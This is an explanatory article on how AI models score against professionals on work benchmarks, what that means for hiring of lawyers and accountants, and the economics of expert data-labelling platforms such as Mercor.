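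Models do much worse on some other tests of legal work. Harvey LAB has 1,749 tasks that attorneys wrote in 24 practice areas, and it grades finished products such as memos and marked-up contracts. The best score on Mercor's page is 27.4%. On RedlineBench, where models negotiate contracts over four alternating turns, the best score is 49.5%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a top score of 12% on a test that covers law, finance and nine other fields.

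These low scores don't mean that a lawyer would do better. Barton (2026) explains in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* that test designers keep making tasks harder until models fail. Some tasks now take a group of experts tens of hours to build, and one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help. To find out whether a model can match a professional, somebody has to give both the same work.

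### Models against professionals

Experts redid a sample of the APEX-Agents tasks, but Vidgen and colleagues didn't report how many the experts passed, so there is no human score to compare with the 84%. Barton, a researcher at Mercor, provides a human score for accounting, using another Mercor benchmark. Twelve licensed American accountants, with an average of five and a half years of experience, each did four simplified tasks from it. They had to search a company's files for the figures needed to close its monthly accounts, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

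The accountants averaged about 37%, and their best attempt scored about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than 10 minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI would help the accountants, but dropped the plan because the model's scores left no room for improvement. The cost per criterion met was $0.21 with the model and $10.35 with an accountant.

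The conditions favoured the model. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company, and missing a single number could ruin a score because the tasks, originally designed to defeat models, hid requirements that built on one another. A junior accountant was expected to score only 30%, so the accountants' 37% was no sign of incompetence. The study was small, with twelve people and four tasks, but the gap is too wide to put down to chance.

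OpenAI's GDPval compares models with people across far more professions. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 mainly digital occupations that account for large shares of pay in their sectors. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, OpenAI had other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's, without telling them which was which. Each comparison counts as a win, a tie or a loss for the model, according to the research group Epoch AI.

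A win therefore means that another professional preferred the model's memo, which may still have contained errors or needed more work before going to a client. Professionals who graded the same work agreed only 71% of the time, and the grading wasn't perfectly blind, since the name of xAI's Grok occasionally appeared in its work.

When OpenAI published *GDPval* in autumn 2025, graders rated work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Both figures include ties, so they don't show how often the model's work was better.

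More recent GDPval results often compare models only with each other. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), for example, gives a rating by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 led the firm's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in late November with 1,866 points, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. If the scale works like chess ratings, graders would prefer Claude's work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. No professional has a rating on this scale, so the April figure is more useful for comparing models with people.

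### From tasks to jobs

A model that does tasks well may still save a professional little time, because somebody has to check its work. OpenAI's researchers estimated the time for a professional who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional, but its work was good enough on only 39% of tasks, so the whole process was 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. This implies that running the model and reviewing its work took about 28% as long as doing the task by hand.

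On a seven-hour task, the professional would spend about 2 hours reviewing the model's work and an average of 4.3 hours redoing it, saving 45 minutes. With GPT-5.5's 84.9% rate of wins or ties and the same review time, redoing would average about one hour, and the professional would save nearly four hours. This estimate treats every win or tie as good enough and leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. Experts who examined the GPT-5 answers that had lost to a human's rated about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

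Lawyers also spend much of their time on work that these tests hardly cover. The lawyers in Vidgen and colleagues' survey spent half their working time on core legal activities. Research, memos and contracts took up 56% of that half, or about 28% of all working time. Much of the remaining 72% went on meetings, correspondence, administration and learning. Models can help with some of this work too, so it isn't safe from automation, but doing well on research tasks doesn't show that they can do it.

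Helen's client was detained outside a shop for four hours. A test would present his story as a finished set of facts. In her office, Helen has to notice that he keeps avoiding one part of the afternoon, and persuade him that she needs to hear about it. She also has to decide whether he would make a good witness, advise him on whether to settle, and question the officer in court. OpenAI's GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive unwritten knowledge.

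Real requests are also usually vaguer than test questions. Professionals rated 89% of the GDPval tasks as well specified. When OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may be better at this. The revised APEX-Agents hides some of a firm's preferences in old emails and documents. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched communications in 93% of its runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, although both were told that useful context might be there.

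Only a licensed lawyer can normally represent someone else in an American court. If a lawyer misses a deadline, her client can sue her for malpractice and the bar can discipline her, and neither remedy works against a model. But these rules protect the profession better than they protect individual lawyers, because they require a lawyer to take responsibility for a case but don't set how many lawyers an office must employ. If reviewing a model's draft takes less than half as long as writing one, a single lawyer could handle work that used to require two. Management consultants, video editors and most of Mercor's other contractors lack even that protection.

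Whether an office then employs fewer lawyers depends on how much more work it can find. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Helen's office could use any time it saved to take cases it now turns away, as long as its funders don't cut its budget. A company that needs lawyers to review 500 supplier contracts a year has no such backlog and would probably pay for fewer hours.

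The tests also cover some professions much better than others. According to Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, only 208 of 923 American occupations have a task with at least five questions in the company's collection of AI benchmarks. Five of the 7 legal occupations meet that threshold, but only 12 of the 89 in the group that includes doctors and nurses do. A high score is therefore better evidence about the future of corporate lawyers than of surgeons.

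### When forecasters expect AI to overtake professionals

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) answered 2047.

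Those dates are far off, even though a model already beats accountants at closing the books, in large part because of the word "every" in the milestone. An AI system that surpassed the best lawyers in 2029 but not the best therapists until 2050 would reach it only in 2050, so Helen can't conclude from the forecast that her profession has more than twenty years left. The institute also polled people in April and May, before the release of Claude Opus 5 and the jump in APEX-Agents scores, so some respondents may now expect earlier dates.

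The forecast could mislead in the other direction too. If AI is cheap and about as good as an average junior, employers can cut jobs long before it beats the top tenth of a profession. They may also keep people after AI has overtaken them, because clients or the law require a human.

### Hiring so far

The best-known studies of AI and employment date from 2025, before the models in the latest tests came out. Among them, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found the clearest decline. It used records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, after accounting for changes that affected each company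 as a whole. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or still growing.

We can learn little about lawyers from that study, because most Americans are at least 25 when they finish law school. But its findings fit the test results, since junior staff do more of the well-defined tasks that models are good at. In an exposed profession, people like Helen, who has eight years of experience, might keep their jobs while their offices stop hiring graduates.

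Harvard economists Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger reached a similar result in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American companies. They counted a company as an AI adopter if it had advertised for people to build AI into its operations. After adoption, junior employment at these companies fell by roughly 8% relative to non-adopters, mostly because they hired fewer people rather than laying them off. Senior employment kept growing. Companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

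A Danish study found no such effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including legal professionals, accountants and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours and compared people who used chatbots with people who didn't. Average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and they ruled out average effects larger than 1%. But their data ended in 2024, and a survey of people with jobs is poorly suited to detecting graduates who couldn't get hired.

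Employment figures for law graduates also showed no slump. The National Association for Law Placement reported that 93.4% of Americans who graduated from law school in 2024 had jobs about ten months later, the highest rate it has recorded. This doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because hiring might have been even stronger without it. Most of these graduates also started work before AI agents could do much of a junior lawyer's research.

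None of these studies isolates the effect of expert training data. They measure exposure to AI in general, which also reflects pretraining, computing power and better software. To measure the experts' effect, economists would need to know which professions the labs had bought data from and when. They could then compare hiring in those professions with hiring in others that had looked equally exposed. But the labs keep these purchases secret. They also probably buy the most data for professions where models are already close to being useful, so hiring in those professions might have fallen anyway.

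Some contractors' histories suggest that AI can displace people who never trained it. AI had reached Katya's field, content marketing, and Lindsay's field, illustration, before either joined Mercor. Models learned to write copy and draw pictures largely from material already online. Legal judgement is harder to collect that way, so the experts who train models may have more influence on whether AI displaces lawyers.

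### What platforms, contractors and scholars expect

Leaders of data platforms expect people to move into new kinds of work, including teaching AI. They think a professional who shows a model once how to do something no longer has to repeat it and can do something more valuable. New occupations have often replaced old ones. But the platforms need experts to keep signing up, so they have a commercial reason to be reassuring.

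They tell investors and customers something less comforting. When Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds imitations of workplace software, Brendan Foody described the purchase as solving "the bottleneck to a frontier lab automating everything that people do", according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026). Foody could consistently believe that AI will do all of today's work and that people will find new work. But even if the economy adjusts, a lawyer can't change professions overnight.

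Some contractors say they are training AI to replace them. Human Resources Director describes Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models in Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor. She found that her corrections became unnecessary within about a week, and came to feel she was making AI "more of a monster". She has since moved into sales. Her experience is good evidence that a model can quickly stop needing a particular correction, which also threatens the training work. It is weaker evidence that AI will replace speech pathologists, because she was correcting the model's writing, not teaching it to treat patients.

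Others doubt that models can learn everything experts know. Malone argues that labs' hiring of experts may show why those experts aren't training AI to take over their jobs. She quotes Mary L. Gray, an anthropologist and co-author of the book *Ghost Work*, who says technology researchers lack training in the "social dynamics and interactions that make us tick". If Gray is right, labs may not know which parts of Helen's job to ask her about.

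Older research supports this doubt. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists who were trying to copy a new type of laser. None could do it from published articles alone, and those who succeeded had been in contact with people from a laboratory that already had a working one. The historian David Noble described a closer parallel in *Forces of Production* (1984). In the 1940s, General Electric developed a system that recorded a machinist's movements on tape while he made a part, then replayed them to make copies. Managers elsewhere preferred machines that engineers could program from drawings, partly to depend less on machinists. Noble found that factories still needed skilled machinists to notice variations in the metal and wear on the tools.

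Reinforcement learning weakens the comparison. A tape could only repeat what the machinist had done, whereas a model makes thousands of its own attempts and is trained towards the ones that score well. Helen doesn't have to explain everything she knows, as long as she can recognise a good answer. But she can do that only for written work. A rubric can reward a model for asking a client about a gap in his story, but it can't easily teach the model to notice the gap from his manner.

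### Whether one expert's refusal matters

Suppose Helen believes that her rubrics will eventually put other lawyers out of work. She might still accept the project because she thinks another lawyer will write them if she doesn't. This is probably true for most experts, since Mercor has large pools of candidates and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants to write GDPval tasks. If no lawyer were available, the lab could use a rubric written by a model. Refusing might delay the batch by a day and cost Helen $4,000.

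The excuse can combine two claims, that her contribution is too small to matter and that somebody else would make it anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover argued against the first in a 1975 paper. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so no villager can notice what any single bandit did, yet together they take all the food. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, however small. By the same reasoning, one rubric among 50,000 could still do some harm.

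Glover's example doesn't refute the second claim. If another bandit was waiting to take the same beans, staying at home would have saved the villagers nothing. Helen's refusal makes a difference only to the extent that her replacement is slower, worse or more expensive. She may still refuse because she doesn't want to take part in something she thinks is wrong, but then her reason is her own conduct, not the effect on other lawyers.

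Scarce experts have more influence. If only 15 available lawyers have handled a particular kind of case and five refuse, the lab may have to pay more, wait, or train its model on something else. A candidate for a general writing project has almost no such influence.

Even experts who believe the work harms their profession have little financial reason to refuse. Suppose Helen earns $4,000 from a project that will eventually cost American lawyers $50,000 in income. If the country's roughly 1.3 million lawyers share that loss equally, she loses about four cents. Every other lawyer faces the same choice, so they could all end up worse off even if each decides sensibly. The calculation leaves out clients, who might gain more from cheaper legal help than lawyers lose.

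Refusing together would be more effective, but American contractors who organise a boycott risk breaking antitrust law. In 1983, about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients for fees set by law refused new cases until the city paid them more. They won the increase, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that their boycott had been illegal. Employees are generally exempt from antitrust law when they strike, and Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on how studios use AI by striking in 2023. If a court decided that Helen was Mercor's employee, she and her colleagues could bargain collectively over what they teach a model as well as what they earn.

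## How long will labs keep paying for experts?

Collective bargaining would help Helen and her colleagues only while labs keep buying their work. So far the labs are buying more. On 10 November 2026, Mercor announced $750 million in new funding at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. Some of that money went to employees who sold their shares (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*), so the company received less than $750 million. Mercor hasn't disclosed how much went to employees, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026).

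### The size of the trade

Platforms like to quote annualised revenue, which is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a company growing this fast, that figure is far higher than what customers paid over the past year. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, or about $167 million for that month. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, according to financial documents seen by The Information. That was still 70% more than in all of 2025. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that the annualised figure had reached $3 billion by the end of October.

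| Company | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion annualised, October 2026 (estimate) | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Handshake (AI training only) | nearly $1 billion annualised, around April 2026 | no recent figure |
| Surge AI | more than $1 billion in 2024 | $25 billion, 2025 |
| Scale AI | about $870 million in 2024 | about $29 billion, June 2025 |

The Information, citing two people who know Handshake's finances, reported that the company's figure was $550 million in January and only $5 million to $10 million one year before the latest count. The revenue figures for Surge and Scale come from press reports and are now two years old. Scale's valuation is based on Meta's purchase of 49% of the company for $14.3 billion.

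No lab publishes its spending on experts, but these figures give a rough minimum. Makers of large AI models supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. If that share also held in June, they were paying Mercor at a rate of about $1.8 billion a year. Adding Handshake, whose customers are presumably similar, brings the total to nearly $3 billion, without counting Surge, Scale or other suppliers. The largest labs spend tens of billions on computing power, so cost alone probably won't make them stop hiring experts.

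### What a platform keeps

All these revenue figures include what platforms pay their contractors. Mercor pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. That leaves roughly $205 million of the $614 million for staff, software, offices and profit. At the same ratio, a lab would pay about $600 for an hour that earns Helen $400, though the split on any one project could be quite different.

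Mercor's valuation is less than seven times its estimated annualised revenue, but about twenty times the third of that revenue it keeps. Investors who accept that price expect Mercor either to bring in much more revenue or to keep a larger share of it.

Mercor's gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46% next year and 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay were the only direct cost, they would receive 44 cents of each dollar that customers spend in 2030.

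That needn't mean lower hourly pay, because Mercor could also raise its margin by repeatedly selling products that it pays experts to make once. This is one attraction of Deeptune, the New York startup it bought in July 2026, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. Mercor can sell access to an imitation accounting program many times, but it has to pay for every hour of an attorney's time. Foody had personally invested in Deeptune before his company bought it, which Dina points to as a possible conflict of interest.

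### Why the work could shrink

A model learns nothing from a question it always answers perfectly, so labs need fewer ordinary tasks in each field as models improve. Models may already be close to perfect at simple accounting, since Claude Opus 5 closes a company's monthly books better than accountants do. Labs could still buy harder accounting tasks, which take longer to write, but fewer accountants can write them, and those who can will spend more of their time finding that the model can already solve the tasks they write.

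This fits the rising demands and falling pay that Mercor workers described to Dzieza. Those interviews appeared in March 2026, during Mercor's fastest growth. Both can be true because a platform can double its spending on contractors but triple their number, leaving each with less work. Rising revenue therefore doesn't guarantee steady work for contractors already on the platform.

Dependence on a few labs is another risk. In *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, Hornstein warns about Mercor's heavy reliance on makers of AI models. If one lab had provided a quarter of Mercor's revenue in June and then left, Mercor would have lost about $42 million a month in revenue, about $28 million of which would have gone to its contractors.

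Their work might only move to another platform, though. When Meta bought its stake in Scale and hired its founder in June 2025, other customers reportedly stopped using Scale, presumably because they didn't want a competitor so close to their data. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that some of this business went to Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $100 million to over $450 million between March and September that year. A contractor can follow the work, but has to apply, sit the tests and wait for a project again.

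A larger threat is that software could do the experts' work. Models already write rubrics that train small models about as well as physicians' rubrics do, though the models' rubrics omit many criteria that experts would include. Simulated workplaces may further reduce the need for people. If an agent has to enter an invoice, for example, a program can check the amount, supplier and date in the accounting software. Mercor says experts remain irreplaceable in complex, high-risk areas such as law. It has a commercial interest in that view, but the argument is sound for a legal memo, which has no single field for a program to check.

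Foody writes that Mercor also spends three times as much on running models as on its employees' salaries. That comparison leaves out contractors' pay, so it isn't evidence that models are replacing contractors. But a company that uses AI this heavily will presumably automate expert tasks wherever customers accept the result.

### Whether AI can replace expert judges

Some of the best evidence comes from AI safety research, where Anthropic has tested models on work that is easy to measure and on work that isn't. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in other models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used public tests to decide what to try next. Twenty-eight experienced researchers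 had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests. The best AI methods beat the researchers' methods, and giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't help.

Those agents had an automatic score that showed when they were right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models without one, asking them to judge which of two proposals for safety research was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four safety researchers scored a set of them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The team kept only judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs.

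The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, or about 55. Random guessing would get 46 on average, and a human researcher was estimated to get 77%, or about 71. Most other models scored so close to chance that the difference could be luck, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

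The human figure was measured differently from the models' figures. For each proposal, the team drew a random score from the researchers in the other discussion pair, then counted how often the preferred proposal got the higher score. For only 50 pairs of proposals had another researcher scored both, and agreement there was 83%. Both figures also depend on how the pairs of proposals were selected. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers' estimated agreement was just 53%. A lab that wants dependable judgements of this kind may need several experts and time for them to argue, which would mean more paid hours for each answer.

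Part of the models' weakness may be easy to fix. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one addressed it. The models may also sometimes have been right when they disagreed with the researchers, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which was worth the effort.

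Other research is more favourable to AI. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, mention broader analyses of "experimental research taste" that now put AI above a human expert baseline. When they compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist, the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

These results suggest that models are good at pursuing a goal somebody else has set, but less reliable at choosing one. Similarly, the best models graded about as well as experts once an expert had written the rubric. None of the studies of research judgement involved legal work, but if the pattern holds in law, a lab could stop paying Helen to apply rubrics well before it could stop paying her to decide that the filing deadline deserves more points than the next steps.

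### Gaps in the tests

Demand for experts may grow because AI tests cover so little of the economy. Mercor's map covers 208 of 923 American occupations but only 924 of their 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. If labs want models that can do all this work, they still have many experts to hire.

Mercor sells the tests that would fill these gaps, and its method tends to make the gaps look large. It started from 29 benchmarks, which an AI model matched to official lists of what each occupation does. Every benchmark except Mercor's own had to be public, so the private tests that labs have already bought don't count. Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks in each group of occupations and left out benchmarks on which the best models already score near the top. An empty space on the map can therefore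 mean either that nobody has tested a task or that models passed the test long ago. Mercor acknowledges most of these limits and calls the results provisional.

The lack of a test for some kind of work doesn't mean labs will commission one. Much of the untested work is physical, such as fitting a boiler, which a language model can't do even if it can explain how. Benchmark coverage rises with the total wages paid in an occupation, which suggests that labs started with the jobs where the most money is at stake. For example, benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose jobs are similarly exposed to AI.

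If labs go on to cover the rest of the occupations on the map, many of the new contractors will come from middle-income office jobs and will accept far less than $400 an hour. The business of hiring people to train models could grow for years while demand for civil rights attorneys like Helen falls.

Mercor's growth plans would be hard for the labs to afford. Foody told Advisor Perspectives in early 2026 that he planned to expand the contractor base from about 30,000 "by many orders of magnitude." Two orders of magnitude, a hundredfold increase, would mean 3 million contractors. Paying them the average of about $930 a week estimated earlier would cost about $145 billion a year.

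Foody now describes a network of more than five million experts "getting paid" to train models. If they split two thirds of $3 billion equally, each would receive about $400 a year, so most of them must be earning little or nothing from this work.

### New customers

Mercor hopes to earn much of its future revenue outside the labs. Foody argues that companies will take a free open model and train it on their own procedures, which costs far less than building a model from scratch. Mercor builds a custom benchmark for each business customer from that customer's own work, and its clients include Citi, Ramp and Blue Owl, according to its fundraising documents. It forecasts that by 2028 it will earn more from AI startups and large companies than from the labs, and that by 2030 the labs will supply less than a third of its revenue.

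Those other customers supplied about 9% in the first half of 2026. Even if the labs' purchases stayed at June's level, the other customers' purchases would have to grow about tenfold in two years to overtake them. Mercor made the forecast while it was asking investors for money. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures also expects companies to buy more as open models improve, but his firm invested in the November round.

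It is also unclear how much of this work would go to outside experts. Suppose a bank requires its lawyers to send any contract with unlimited liability to a particular committee. A model trained for the bank has to follow that rule, which the bank's own lawyers know and Helen doesn't. Mercor could earn a good deal from organising such a project while its contractors supplied only the general legal knowledge.

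Some companies may also hesitate because of Mercor's work for AI labs. Sacra points out that banks and law firms are unlikely to give labs data that the labs could use to automate their business, and that Mercor gets around this by hiring people who used to work there. A law firm might not want Mercor to build its private tests too, particularly after Foody wrote that "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other."

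There are new buyers among AI developers too. Mercor has told investors that its customers include two younger American labs, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. It also plans to open an office in Asia next year and win more customers there, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The planned office is modest evidence of demand, and ByteDance already recruits experts through its own platform. A Chinese developer might well pay for experts in medicine or engineering, where much of the knowledge is the same everywhere, but it would have less use for an expert on lawsuits against American police departments.

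### What would settle the question

Average pay is a poor guide to demand. Suppose a lab buys 100 hours from attorneys at $150 an hour and 900 hours of general work at $50, an average of $60. A year later it buys 80 hours from attorneys at $120 and 120 hours of general work at $45. The average has risen to $75, although both rates have fallen and the lab is spending a quarter as much.

The rate for the same task over time would be far more informative. The clearest example so far is the cut from $21 to $16 for tagging Instagram videos, but that work doesn't require professional training. The offers to civil rights attorneys of $90 in August and up to $400 in October can't establish a trend, because the recruiters may have wanted different things. If several platforms lowered their rates over a year for writing and reviewing the same kind of legal rubric, that would be good evidence of decline,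 and stronger evidence if they kept the same requirements and had no trouble filling the places.

Experts' earnings depend on hours as much as rates. A platform could keep advertising $400 an hour while the typical attorney's work fell from 40 hours a year to 4. Mercor could reveal such a drop by using its time records to publish the median hours offered in each profession, including people who passed every check and got no work. Growth in that median would support Foody's case much better than growth in revenue or in the size of the network.

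The last thing to watch is how many rubrics AI writes and how long experts spend correcting them. If Helen takes two hours to write a rubric at $400 an hour, the lab pays her $800. If a model drafts it and she corrects it in 30 minutes, the lab pays her $200. A lab that then ordered three times as many rubrics would spend 25% less on her time, while one that ordered six times as many would spend 50% more. A rising share of AI-written rubrics would therefore point to falling demand for experts only if their total hours fell as well. If labs began training their best models on rubrics that no expert had checked, and independent professionals still preferred the results, it would be hard to justify paying Helen for this work, even at a lower rate.
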